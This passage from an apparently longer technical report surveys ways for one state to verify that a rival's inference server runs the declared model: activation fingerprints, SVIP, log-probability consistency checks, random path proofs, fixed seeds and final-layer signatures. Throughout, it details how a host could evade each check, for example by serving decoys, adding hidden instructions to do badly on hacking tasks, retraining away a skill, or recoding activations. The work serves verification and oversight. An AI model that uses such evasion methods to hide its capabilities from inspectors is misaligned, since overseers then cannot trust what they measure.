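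The two results are compatible. Ong and colleagues' perfect results cover different models, changed prompts and 32-bit versus 16-bit arithmetic, but not 4-bit copies. *DiFR* objects to the threshold more than to the fingerprint. A classifier that *DiFR* trained on TOPLOC's differences, averaged over a few tokens, also detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly. Compression shifts every fingerprint a little, but a fixed limit of 38 exponents misses these small shifts because it must be high enough to accept the worst honest run of any model on any accepted chip.

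Activation-DiFR still needs less data for the same result. *DiFR* measured how many fingerprint bytes per token each method needed to detect the harder change, the 8-bit working memory, with a score of 0.999. The verifier used an H200 chip throughout.

| Model and host's chip | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B on H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B on A100 | 7.25 | 32 |

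The difference between the last two rows matters more to an inspector than the difference between the methods. Changing the chip raised Activation-DiFR's requirement 26-fold and TOPLOC's 57-fold. Ong and colleagues had already written that a verifier might reliably tell 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic only on the same chips with the same attention code.

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, retested TOPLOC with their own attacks and put its detection rate at 82.59%. TOPLOC did well on the taco-style instructions from its original paper and worse when the attackers added noise inside the model or swapped names and adjectives in the prompt. Baser and colleagues argue that checking only the last layer misses changes that leave the final activations nearly intact. The argument is sound, and it is another reason to fingerprint the layer that the probe reads. The 82.59% figure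 deserves some caution because it comes from the designers of a competing method, which scored 96.02%, and because the same comparison gives a detection rate of 0% to a check that uses the whole final activation. The comparison used Llama 2 13B, whose activations have 5,120 entries, and a check that uses all of them should not do worse than TOPLOC, which uses 128.

None of these experiments tested the case that worries State A most, in which State B trains the model a little further to remove one skill. Compressing the weights changes the activations on every prompt, but further training on a narrow subject may change them mainly on that subject, so averaging over general traffic could dilute the difference. The facility would do better to rerun the inspectors' own hacking tasks and score them separately.

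### A test that only the declared model should pass

TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR need the weights for every check, because the verifier has to rerun the model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs them only once. The check is meant for a platform that connects customers with small companies renting out computers. The platform trains the check, and the customer then runs it on an ordinary machine.

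The test asks whether hidden states contain what the declared model would have put there. It works as follows.

1. The customer holds a secret, a string of 48 random bits. The platform gives the host an encoded version of the secret but not the secret itself.
2. The host runs the declared model on the customer's prompt and takes the final hidden states of the prompt's tokens.
3. The host feeds these, with the encoded secret, into a small network that the platform has supplied. The network returns a single vector of about 4 kilobytes, which the host sends with its answer.
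4. The customer runs a second small network on that vector to get 128 numbers. Separately, the customer computes 128 target numbers from the prompt and the secret, using a third network.
5. If the two sets of numbers are close enough, the host passes.

The platform trains the first two networks to hit the target using only the declared model's hidden states, so another model's hidden states should miss it. Without the secret, the host could compute the target and search directly for a vector that produces it, and would not need to run a language model. When Sun and colleagues tried this on a version of the test without secrets, it worked 99.90% of the time.

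They trained tests for five open models with 13 to 70 billion weights and tried six decoys with 1.5 to 7 billion. They set the distance limit to reject about 5% of honest queries. The first columns below come from conversations like those in the training data, and the others from the worse of two unfamiliar collections of prompts. (The paper calls a false alarm a "false negative".)

| Declared model | False alarms, familiar prompts | Most often accepted decoy, familiar prompts | False alarms, unfamiliar prompts | Most often accepted decoy, unfamiliar prompts |
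|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 4.41% | 2.44% | 6.80% | 5.12% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 3.47% | 0.00% | 15.35% | 0.00% |
| OPT 30B | 3.42% | 0.83% | 6.37% | 0.24% |
| Falcon 40B | 3.02% | 0.01% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.13% | 2.07% | 13.18% | 6.47% |

These rates are for one query, and combining queries reduces them quickly. For Llama 3.1 70B against a 7-billion-weight decoy, Sun and colleagues accept the host if it passes at least half of 30 queries. They put the chance of rejecting an honest host at $1.7 \times 10^{-49}$, using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate so far from the average. An exact calculation gives about $10^{-16}$, which is still negligible. But the rule assumes that the host cheats on every query. If State B used a decoy only for questions about hacking, it would pass nearly all the others and be accepted.

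The decoys were also easy to detect. Each had shorter hidden states than the declared model, and the experimenters used a random matrix to stretch them to the right length, which left little for the test to match. For Llama 2 13B, the test accepted plain random numbers 1.97% of the time, about as often as it accepted the decoys.

Sun and colleagues did test a host that trains an adapter, a small network that converts a decoy's hidden states into imitations of the declared model's. With 400 example prompts under one secret, the adapter passed less than half the time for Llama 2 13B, and the test for the 70-billion-weight model withstood at least 600 examples. They therefore recommend changing the secret every 400 to 600 queries. This limits a host that can learn only from its customers' prompts. State B has the declared model, the platform's network and the encoded secret, so it could make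 as many examples as it liked from its own prompts. It has little reason to do so, since running the declared model in parallel passes the test without an adapter.

A host can also pose as a customer, collect pairs of secrets and their encodings, and learn to decode them. In the experiments, this attack recovered no secrets with 10,000 pairs, 12% to 40% with 200,000, and 60% to 92% with a million. It works less well between states than in the market, because in an inspection State A would be the only customer and State B would have no pairs to collect.

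The test covers only the prompt, but the signs of a model holding back may appear mostly while it writes its answer. Sun and colleagues mention extending the method to answers as future work. They did not test edits or altered copies. The target depends on the content of the prompt, so hidden states with a single direction removed would probably still be close to it.

SVIP could let one state check a rival's inference without access to the model's weights. Training its small networks takes the declared model's hidden states on 150,000 prompts and under an hour and a half on one chip. A joint facility could do this once and give the networks to State A, which could then check each query in about six milliseconds. The facility would have to compute the hidden states itself from the deposited copy of the model. If State B supplied them, it could take them from the decoy, and the test would then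 accept the decoy and reject the declared model.

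## Do the activations fit the model's own output?

Fingerprints and SVIP both require access to the declared weights at least once. An inspector who has never had that access can still check whether the activations State B reports match its answer, because the server samples each token according to the scores $z = Wh$, where $h$ is the hidden state after any rescaling. If State B changes $h$ after the model has generated its answer, the reported hidden state no longer matches the text.

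### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and each of its activations is two numbers. Its true final hidden state is (1, 2), but State B reports (2, 1).

| Token | Row of the output matrix | True score | True probability | Score from the reported state | Probability from the reported state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.090 | 2 | 0.245 |
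| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.090 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.665 | 3 | 0.665 |

Token C is the most likely under both states, so an inspector who compares only the most likely token won't notice the edit. The inspector can detect it from the other two tokens as the text gets longer. Each B is $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable under the true state as under the reported one, each A is less probable by the same factor, and each C is equally probable under both. Since the server draws B 24.5% of the time and A 9.0% of the time, the natural logarithm of the odds against the reported state grows by an average of $0.245 - 0.090 = 0.155$ nats per token. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1, or 6.9 nats, takes about 45 tokens.

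That figure assumes that the inspector can test the reported state against the true one. An inspector who knows only the reported state can compare how surprising the tokens were, on average, with how surprising they should be under that state. In the example, this test needs about 170 tokens to have a 50% chance of catching the edit at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000.

Smaller edits take more text to detect. The evidence per token is at best about half the variance of the changes in the scores, so an edit that typically moves scores by 0.1 takes about 1,400 tokens to reach odds of 1,000 to 1, and one that moves them by 0.01 takes about 140,000. An inspection of ten million tokens would have enough text for either. But some directions may barely affect the scores, and a probe can read a direction that the output matrix maps to nearly zero.

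Log-probabilities are much quicker, because one token is enough to show a mismatch. If the server returns them, they are −2.41, −1.41 and −0.41 for A, B and C, whereas the reported state implies −1.41, −2.41 and −0.41. However, the host supplies these log-probabilities and can compute them from the false state too. Log-probabilities obtained through separate access would not have that weakness.

All of this requires the output matrix. With 128,000 tokens and 8,192 numbers per activation, the matrix has about a billion entries. That is a small part of a large model, but State B may still refuse to hand it over. Refusing would protect little if State B already returned the score of every token. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how to use those scores to work out the length of the hidden state and then recover the matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

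### Fitting the output matrix

An inspector who receives both hidden states and log-probabilities can estimate the matrix directly. Write $\ell_i$ for the log-probability of token $i$ and $w_i$ for its row of the matrix. Converting scores to probabilities subtracts the same amount from every log-probability, so that amount cancels when the inspector subtracts one token's value from another's:

$$\ell_i - \ell_r = (w_i - w_r)\cdot h.$$

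The inspector knows the left side and $h$. Each activation has $D$ numbers, so each row difference has $D$ unknowns, and $D$ pairs with sufficiently varied states determine them. The inspector then predicts the log-probabilities for pairs not used in the fit.

In the example, the reference token $r$ is C. Suppose State B has honestly reported the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) with their log-probabilities. These reports fix the row differences as (0, −1) for A and (−1, 0) for B. State B now reports (2, 1) with log-probabilities from the true state, (1, 2). The fit predicts log-probability differences from C of −1 for A and −2 for B, but the reported log-probabilities give −2 and −1.

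*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves the relation that the test relies on, and uses it to compress log-probabilities. The test itself has only been derived on paper. No experiment appears to have tried it on a host that falsifies hidden states, so it is unclear how well it would cope with rounding. It would need little data: for a model with 8,192 numbers per activation, at least 8,192 tokens, or about eight answers of 1,000 tokens, and some multiple of that to average out noise. The inspector can fit a few hundred vocabulary entries and ignore the rest. If the server returns only the 20 most likely tokens each time, the fit takes longer, because each activation helps fit only the 20 tokens returned with it.

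State B can pass the test by recoding every activation vector in the same way. If it always swaps the two numbers, the inspector fits the rows as (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and (2, 1) becomes the right report for (1, 2). The same holds for any invertible matrix $R$. If State B sends $Rh$, the inspector fits $WR^{-1}$, and every prediction is correct.

A fixed recoding is less of a problem than this suggests. An inspector without the weights probably has to train its probe on the activations State B sends, and a linear probe can adapt to $R$ as easily as the fitted matrix does. If State B changes the recoding after the inspector has trained the probe, the old fit stops working. The earlier edit removed the component along $v$ completely, which is not invertible, so it leaves errors wherever the scores depend on that component. Shrinking the component to a thousandth of its size is invertible.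 In 16-bit numbers, rounding what remained would spoil the fit, but in 32-bit numbers the edit could pass.

A decoy passes even more easily. If State B runs last year's model and sends that model's states and log-probabilities, the two fit perfectly. State B can also edit the declared model's final state, compute the log-probabilities from the edited state and draw the text from them. The test therefore catches a host that edits its reported states after generating the output and fails to change the output to match. It takes little enough compute to be worth running anyway.

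### Checking the middle layers along random paths

The output matrix says nothing directly about layer 40, where the inspectors' probe reads. Layer 40 affects the answer only through the weights of the later layers, so checking that link requires some access to those weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes to check a small random part of the computation:

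1. After training, the host publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. For each query, it runs the model and sends the output together with a commitment to every activation.
3. The inspector sends a random value, which selects a path. The path starts at one number in the output, moves to one of the numbers that feed into it, and continues back to the input.
4. For each number on the path, the host reveals all the activations and weights that feed into it, with proofs that they match the commitments.
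5. The inspector recomputes each number and accepts the run if they all agree.

In a simple network, step 5 checks that $a_j = \phi\big(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\big)$, where the $a_i$ are the numbers feeding into $a_j$ and $\phi$ is a fixed function. An initial version checked one random number anywhere in the model. It worked badly because the differences between two models appear mainly in the late layers, so a check in an early layer usually passes. A full path always reaches the input, which the query fixes.

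The random choice must come after the host has committed, as with the random matrix in Activation-DiFR. Otherwise the host can make its changes in the layers that nobody will check, as Baser and colleagues note of their own method, which checks selected layers.

The language-model experiments used Llama 2 7B. The declared model was the chat version, and the substitute was the base version from which Meta had trained it. Their weight matrices differed by about 5% on average. On 25 short texts, the gap between their activations grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last, and it was never zero. The researchers then tried to forge activations. One attack used an optimiser to search for an input that would make the chat model produce a chosen output. Over about 3.5 million paths, the forged activations never came closer than 0.373 to the true ones. Another attack swapped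 the scores of the most and least likely tokens and searched for early activations that would lead to the swapped scores. Its smallest gap was 0.031.

These gaps measure the distance from the declared model's true activations, which the inspector does not have. The protocol instead compares each reported number with the reported numbers that feed into it. Suppose State B runs the declared model on a milder question and commits to those activations. They would be far from the true ones, yet each would follow correctly from the layer before, so the path would expose the substitution only at the input. The forgery results are encouraging, but they do not directly measure how often the protocol would catch a forger.

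The researchers also note that a single path has at most a 1 in $N$ chance of catching one changed number, where $N$ is the width of the widest layer. If State B altered only its report of layer 40, layer 41 would no longer follow from it. But State B can run the later layers from the altered version, so that the altered numbers are the only false ones. Removing the component along $v$ changes nearly all of the layer's numbers, so almost any path would hit one. A more careful host could get the same probe reading by changing 100 of 4,096 numbers, each by about twice its usual size. Each path would then have a 2.4% chance of catching the change, and 100 paths would have a 92% chance. Protecting a language model against a host that may forge anything remains an open problem.

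*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a related scheme that always proves the step from the final state to the output token, so the token can't be changed afterwards, and proves a random selection of the other pieces of the computation. For the small model TinyLlama, it divided the run into 47 pieces and proved two fixed ones plus five of the other 45, which took 22% as long as proving everything. A single false piece among the 45 would have an 11% chance of being checked. If State B falsified one of these pieces in every query, 40 queries would give a 99% chance of catching it. If it cheated on only a few hacking tasks, the inspectors would do better to have those runs proved in full.

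Path sampling takes little compute, but it reveals the model's weights. On one consumer graphics card, committing to a run of Llama 2 7B took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a path took about 12, compared with 388 seconds to produce a full cryptographic proof with an earlier system, zkLLM. Each path reveals roughly one row from every weight matrix it crosses, so 10,000 random paths would reveal about nine-tenths of the rows in a matrix with 4,096. A state that will not share its weights could not accept this. The checks would have to take place in a joint facility, or State B would have to prove in zero knowledge that the numbers on each path agree, which the researchers suggest as future work.

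### Genuine activations for borrowed text

Every check so far in this section can pass even if the declared model did not write the answer. In a parallel run where a weak decoy writes the text and the declared model only reads it, the declared model's log-probabilities still follow from its activations, and any path the inspectors check through its computation is correct. The inspectors would conclude that the declared model is bad at hacking, based on the decoy's answer. *DiFR* calls checks of this kind proofs of "reconstructability", as opposed to "generation authenticity".

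The tokens still carry some evidence, because the declared model should, on average, assign lower probability to the tokens in a decoy's text than to those in its own. Cross-entropy measures this difference, but *DiFR* found it easy to defeat. A copy with compressed weights normally produces text with slightly higher cross-entropy, and lowering the copy's temperature brings the average back to the expected value. Detectors based on cross-entropy then did little better than guessing. State B could go further by having the decoy write a hundred answers and sending the one with the lowest cross-entropy under the declared model. *DiFR* considers such searches unattractive to a commercial provider because of the extra computation, but a state would hardly notice it.

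### Fixing the random seed

A host can substitute text because an honest model could have written many different answers. Servers draw tokens with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed series of random-looking values. If the inspector sets the seed, the declared model should produce almost exactly one text, which removes most of the host's freedom to substitute another.

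Many serving programs, including vLLM, add a random value $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. The random values follow the Gumbel distribution, which gives every token its correct probability. In the three-token example, let $T = 1$ and suppose the seed produces 0.2, 1.5 and 0.1. The true scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 1.2, 3.5 and 3.1, so the server must pick B. The scores from the false state become 2.2, 2.5 and 3.1, which would make it pick C.

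Token-DiFR, the other method in *DiFR*, measures how far the host's token was from winning. The verifier runs a reference copy once over the finished text and adds the same random values. If the host sent token $t$ and the verifier would have picked $\hat t$, the score is

$$\delta = (z_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (z_t + T g_t).$$

It is zero when the tokens agree. If the host had sent C in the example, it would be $3.5 - 3.1 = 0.4$. The verifier averages it over many tokens, capping very large values so that a few outliers do not dominate.

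*DiFR* reports that over 98% of tokens match in honest runs, but the share depends on the model and the setup. These are the matches between the host's tokens and those of a verifier that used vLLM on an H200 chip:

| What the host ran | Qwen3-30B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same chip and program | 100% | 99% |
| Older A100 chip | 97% | 99% |
| Different serving program | 95% | 99% |
| 8-bit memory of earlier tokens | 96% | 97% |
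| 4-bit weights | 93% | 92% |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 76% |

Even with the wrong seed, most tokens match, because the model is nearly certain of them. For Qwen3-30B, the honest program that *DiFR* left out of its main pool matches less often than the 8-bit memory, so counting matches cannot separate the two. The size of the gaps gives more information. With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR detected the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B with a score of 0.9993 across all thresholds and 0.977 under the 1% limit on false alarms. The latter score reached 1.00 with 1,000 tokens. The 8-bit memory took 10,000 tokens to detect, and the wrong seed took about 100.

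The wrong-seed result is the most relevant to borrowed text because it shows that the method detects plausible text that the agreed seed would not have produced. *DiFR* did not test text from an entirely different model. A decoy that used the inspector's seed would match on many of the easy tokens, but it would have to imitate the declared model's scores closely to match as well as a 4-bit copy, which the method already detects.

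Seeds also help an inspector who has the output matrix but no reference copy. The inspector can compute the scores from the reported final hidden state, add the random values generated from the seed, and check whether the host's token has the highest total. In the three-token example, the true and false hidden states pick different tokens 24% of the time, so a 25-token sample has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one disagreement. State B can still avoid detection by sampling its text from the edited hidden state. Only a rerun on the declared weights would then reveal the edit.

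Even with a fixed seed, State B would have a little control over the output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* estimates that about 2% of tokens are branching points, where numerical noise can change which token is chosen, usually between two candidates. An answer of 1,000 tokens would have about 20 such points and up to a million variants. State B could search these for the weakest answer, but it could choose only between tokens that were almost tied. The paper studies an attacker who controls the server and hides stolen weights in its answers, but the setting is otherwise close to an inspection. Its method depends on two safeguards that inspectors would also need: a tamper-evident log of every input, output and seed, and a private random choice of which answers to recheck.

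An inspector should not accuse a host over a single token, because in that study about 0.1% of honestly drawn tokens from Qwen3-30B received the most suspicious score possible. The researchers therefore added a second test, which treats a mismatched token as dangerous only if it also ranks low among the model's raw scores. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) finds that this rule still raises alarms on honest traffic and misses an attack that ignores the seed.

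Better software could remove the ambiguity. *Vosti* is a serving program designed so that a token's scores depend only on the program's configuration and the text so far, even when the server reuses earlier work. Two requests with the same prompt and random state therefore produce the same tokens. If State B agreed to use such a program and the facility ran it in the same configuration, every token should match, and one mismatch would show that something had changed.

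At temperature zero, the server always picks the most likely token, so no seed is needed. *DiFR* used this setting to check five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Two gave results close to the versions they advertised, and three diverged more. Two of those three used an older conversation format with an older system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), which probably explains much of the difference. An inspector would want to know about any such instructions, even if a customer might see them as harmless. A host could also use the declared model only at temperature zero, so inspectors should test the settings that matter to them.

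Hidden instructions are a problem for seeded checks too. The facility can reproduce the text only if it has the model's full input, including any secret instructions that State B puts before the question. If State B gives these only to the facility, the tokens will match even when State B has instructed the model to do badly at hacking. The facility would have to examine the instructions as well as rerun the model with them, or the inspectors would have to insist on a run without any.

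## Signatures left by the final layer

A decoy passes the fitted-matrix test because its hidden states and log-probabilities agree with each other. But those log-probabilities come from the decoy's own output matrix, and an output matrix limits which log-probabilities a model can produce. An inspector who knows the declared model's limits can check a server's output against them without rerunning the model. Researchers call such a limit a signature, because two models almost never share one. They have described three, mainly to identify which model produced an output.

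### Why some outputs are impossible

In the three-token example, the output matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A final hidden state $(h_1, h_2)$ therefore gives A the score $h_1$, B the score $h_2$ and C the score $h_1 + h_2$, so C's score is always the sum of the other two. The model can produce the scores (1, 2, 3), but no text can make it produce (1, 2, 4). Plotted as points in three-dimensional space, all the possible sets of scores lie on one plane.

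Real models have the same limitation on a larger scale. The scores $z = Wh$ are a weighted sum of the columns of $W$, which has one column for each number in the hidden state. In Google's open model Gemma, 2,048 numbers determine the scores of 256,000 tokens, so the scores lie in a 2,048-dimensional subspace of a 256,000-dimensional space.

Most models also normalise the hidden state just before the last multiplication, which gives every state the same length. Suppose the squared length in the example is always 5, as it is for the state (1, 2). The possible scores then satisfy two equations:

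$$z_C = z_A + z_B, \qquad z_A^2 + z_B^2 = 5.$$

The hidden states lie on a circle with a radius of about 2.24. The matrix stretches that circle more in some directions than in others, which turns it into an ellipse. For example, the state (1.58, 1.58) becomes the scores (1.58, 1.58, 3.16), which have length 3.87, while (1.58, −1.58) becomes (1.58, −1.58, 0), which still has length 2.24. The scores (1, 1, 2) lie on the plane but not on the ellipse, because the squares of the first two scores must add up to 5 and here they add up to 2. In a real model the ellipse has thousands of dimensions. Many models also stretch and shift the normalised state by fixed amounts. The result is still an ellipse, with a different shape and position.

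Log-probabilities differ from scores by an unknown constant, so the inspector loses one dimension. In a vocabulary of three, that would be enough to hide the rule about C. Adding a fourth token, D, with the row (1, −1), gives the inspector a rule to check again, because A's log-probability then always lies halfway between C's and D's, whatever the constant. For the state (1, 2), the log-probabilities of A, B, C and D are −2.42, −1.42, −0.42 and −4.42.

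### The linear signature

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) and *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Yang and Wu, 2024) proposed identifying a model by the subspace its scores span. The inspector needs either the output matrix $W$ or as many linearly independent outputs from the genuine model as the hidden state has dimensions. Given a new output $s$, the inspector finds the state $\hat x$ for which $W\hat x$ is closest to $s$ and measures the remaining distance, $d = \lVert s - W\hat x\rVert$. This distance is zero for a genuine output, apart from rounding, and 0.58 for the impossible scores (1, 2, 4).

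A single complete output is enough to distinguish a model from close versions of itself. Finlayson and colleagues took one from a training checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and found that it matched that checkpoint but not the ones saved just before and after it.

The check needs more scores than the hidden state has numbers, because a shorter list fits almost any matrix. *What do your logits know?* (2026) assumes that a standard interface shows only the 20 highest scores, which is far too few, so an inspector would have to negotiate for complete outputs. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per score, each output takes 256 kilobytes, so a few hundred would be no burden. State B might still object, since the same paper found that even the top 20 scores reveal details of the input that the question did not ask about.

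An inspector who holds no part of the model can still measure the size of its hidden state from its outputs. Once the inspector has collected as many independent outputs as the hidden state has numbers, every further output is a combination of those already collected. If State B declares a model with 8,192 numbers per state but the inspector never finds more than 4,096 independent outputs, a smaller model is answering. Noise does not easily hide the size. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added noise as large as a typical score to a toy model's output and still recovered the right number. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes a way to hide the size by adding small random components to the last layer, which made a model with 768 numbers per state look as if it had 1,024.

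Even an outsider can forge the linear signature cheaply by collecting enough outputs to work out the space they occupy, then placing any output inside it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* recovered the output matrices of two small OpenAI models for under $20 in queries and estimated that recovering gpt-3.5-turbo's would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then restricted their interfaces to make such recovery harder.

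### The ellipse

To check the ellipse, the inspector needs the output matrix and the fixed stretch and shift that follow normalisation. The inspector works back from the log-probabilities to the normalised state and measures its length. For example, the scores (1, 1, 2) lead back to the state (1, 1), whose squared length is 2 instead of the expected 5. One complete output is enough for this check, as it is for the linear signature.

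Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, tested whether the ellipse identifies the model that produced an output. They used four open-weight models: Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. They first moved each model's outputs into the other models' spaces, which copies the linear signature and leaves only the ellipse to distinguish the models. The model that produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it.

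An outsider who wants to forge this signature has to find the ellipse from points on it. An ellipse in two dimensions has five unknowns, so five points fix it. In $D$ dimensions it has $D(D+3)/2$ unknowns, and the forger needs about that many outputs. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the price of the queries at OpenAI's rates in September 2025:

| Model | Numbers per hidden state | Outputs needed | Cost of queries |
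|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| 70-billion-weight model at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The forger must then fit the ellipse, which takes time that grows with the sixth power of $D$, so doubling the hidden state size multiplies the time by 64. The researchers timed the fit for up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors and extrapolated to thousands of years for a 70-billion-weight model, a figure they offer only as a rough guide. They also note that this difficulty falls far short of a cryptographic guarantee, since a better algorithm could remove much of it.

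### Token rankings

The third signature uses only the order of the tokens from most to least likely. With four tokens there are 24 possible orders. In the example, A's score always lies between C's and D's, so the model can produce only the eight orders in which A comes between C and D. The share of orders a model can produce shrinks very quickly with size. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that a model with 32,000 tokens and 400 numbers per state can produce about $10^{2608}$ rankings out of more than $10^{130000}$, so a ranking from one model is almost certain to be impossible for another.

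The inspector can check a reported token ranking using only the output matrix. To do this, the inspector uses a linear program, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many inequalities at once, to search for a hidden state that would put the tokens in the reported order. If none exists, the ranking did not come from that matrix. The inspector can also check just the top $k$ tokens by requiring them to appear in the right order and ahead of all the rest.

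Finlayson and colleagues took 100 rankings of all 50,304 tokens from a late checkpoint of Pythia-70M. They then trained the model for one more step on a single document, which changed no weight by more than 0.000122. The updated model could not have produced any of the full rankings they tested. Shorter rankings are enough to distinguish models that differ more. For an unrelated random matrix, fewer than the top 100 tokens revealed a mismatch. They also tested one ranking from the larger Olmo 3 8B against its instruction-tuned version, and the ranking became impossible once it included the top 2,481 tokens. Each check at that size took two to three minutes.

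Ranking every token takes more precision than servers normally use. BF16 has only 128 values between 8 and 16, so a server that scored 50,304 tokens in that format would give many of them the same score. State B would have to do the last multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic, or the inspector would have to accept tied tokens in either order.

Rankings are meant to protect the output matrix, but with enough full rankings, the researchers recovered an approximate copy of Pythia-70M's. The copy was too coarse to forge the signature, but a state might still refuse to reveal it. The researchers suggest limiting each ranking to as many tokens as the hidden state has numbers, which was enough to tell similar models apart and revealed much less of the matrix.

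State A may be able to collect token rankings without asking State B. If a public service lets customers ban tokens, a customer can request the most likely next token, ban it, and repeat. Reaching the ranking depth that distinguished the two Olmo models would take 2,481 one-token queries.

### What the hardness proof covers

The title of the 2026 paper calls the ranking signature unforgeable, but the theorem states only that finding a matrix that allows a given set of rankings is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no fast method solves all such problems.

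The proof uses two-dimensional hidden states, so each token is a point in the plane whose coordinates are its row of the matrix. A hidden state is a direction, and the ranking is the order of the points along it. Rotating the direction by 180 degrees produces a series of rankings, each differing from the last by one swap. Some series look valid but match no arrangement of points, and the smallest example has five points. Mathematicians had already proved that deciding whether a series matches any arrangement is NP-hard. A fast method for finding a matrix from its rankings would also decide this, so no such method exists unless P = NP.

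This result covers only the worst case. The difficulty of a typical case is unknown, and a real model's rankings might be easier to fit than the ones in the proof. In a test on a small random matrix with 128 tokens and 64 numbers per state, the fitting method usually failed with more than 50 rankings. With 48 it succeeded in three of five attempts, but the fitted matrices could not produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original matrix.

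The theorem also doesn't cover the simplest kind of forgery, faking a single output. A forger might produce one new ranking that passes the check without finding the matrix. Reversing an allowed ranking gives another allowed ranking, but it puts the least likely token first. Nobody has shown whether a forger can produce a believable ranking without the matrix, and the same question is open for the ellipse.

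### A host that owns the final layer

These difficulties apply only to outsiders who lack the weights. State B has the weights, so it can take any hidden state, rescale it to the right length and multiply it by the declared matrix, and the result will pass all three checks. The false state (2, 1) from the earlier example gives the scores (2, 1, 3), which lie on both the plane and the ellipse.

The checks test only the last step, so any hidden state passes them. This helps an honest host, since numerical noise in the earlier layers only produces a slightly different hidden state, which still passes, but it also lets changes to those layers go unnoticed. An edit to the reported layer-40 activations leaves both the signature and a fingerprint of the final hidden state intact. A copy with compressed weights will usually pass the ellipse check too, according to Finlayson and colleagues, because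 providers generally leave the output matrix uncompressed.

The altered copy that can no longer write attack code is the more serious problem, because State B can freeze the final layer and train only the layers before it. Yang and Wu ran a nearly identical experiment on Gemma to detect stolen models. They trained copies further on two ordinary datasets, changing either the attention layers or the final layer, and measured the distance between 300 outputs from each copy and the original model's output space.

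| Model that answered | Average distance from the original's space |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.00008 |
| Copies with retrained attention layers | 0.00007 to 0.00011 |
| Copies with a retrained final layer | 670,000 to 760,000 |
| Gemma 2, a later model | 550,000 |

The copies with retrained attention layers are indistinguishable from the original. This suited Yang and Wu's purpose, because a thief who retrains a stolen model that way still gets caught. It is a problem for State A's inspectors, who would see a perfect match even if State B had retrained the model to hide what the original could do.

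Even if the inspectors could compare every output, a perfect match would not settle what happens inside the model. In Khilar's toy model, adding two neurons that cancel each other out changes a layer's internal numbers without changing any output. In the same model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change with no visible effect, because they were never used in processing the inputs.

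A match therefore shows that whoever produced the output had the declared final layer, but it shows nothing about the earlier layers. A mismatch is much stronger evidence once the inspector has ruled out innocent causes. Rounding, added noise and changes of temperature all move outputs off the signature, though a constant temperature is easy to recognise because it moves every output the same distance from the ellipse. If none of these explains the mismatch, the server is not using the final layer that the inspector holds.

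In a theft case, by contrast, a match is strong evidence of copying, but a mismatch proves little because the thief may have retrained the final layer to escape detection. For that situation, Yang and Wu have a second test that counts how many new dimensions the suspect's outputs add to the original model's space. Copies with a retrained final layer added 11 to 22, while Gemma 2 added 300, the most the test could count. After a mismatch, an inspector could use this test to tell an altered copy of the declared model from an unrelated one.

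### Leaving the signature with a third party

State B might refuse to give State A its output matrix but agree to leave it in a joint facility. Finlayson and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for companies, in which the law would require each provider to share its ellipse with a trusted third party that could judge whether a disputed output came from the provider's model. The third party would need only the parameters of the last steps, and would never see the rest of the weights or the prompt. State B could therefore keep its hidden instructions secret, which it could not do if the facility reran the model.

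State B would deposit the model's final layer when it declared the model, and the facility would test outputs from the inspection server against that layer. This would expose a careless substitution, such as serving last year's model under the new model's name. But State B chooses what to deposit, as it does with a reference copy, so it could deposit last year's final layer too.

The arrangement could do more to settle disputes about evidence. Suppose State A publishes an alarming answer from State B's model, with its log-probabilities, and State B calls it a fabrication. If the log-probabilities lie on the deposited ellipse and State A has never held that ellipse, State A is unlikely to have invented them, because they are hard for an outsider to forge. The inspectors should not ask for the ellipse, since holding it would let State B accuse them of using it to forge evidence.

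State A could still cheat by saving genuine outputs and rearranging them to spell out a different answer, since each output carries its own signature. Finlayson and colleagues suggest keeping a database of everything the provider has ever produced, which they concede may cost too much for a commercial service. An inspection's output is small enough to store this way. The full log-probabilities for ten million tokens would take about 2.6 terabytes, and the facility could record them in order as the server produced them.

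## Comparing the inspection server with separate access

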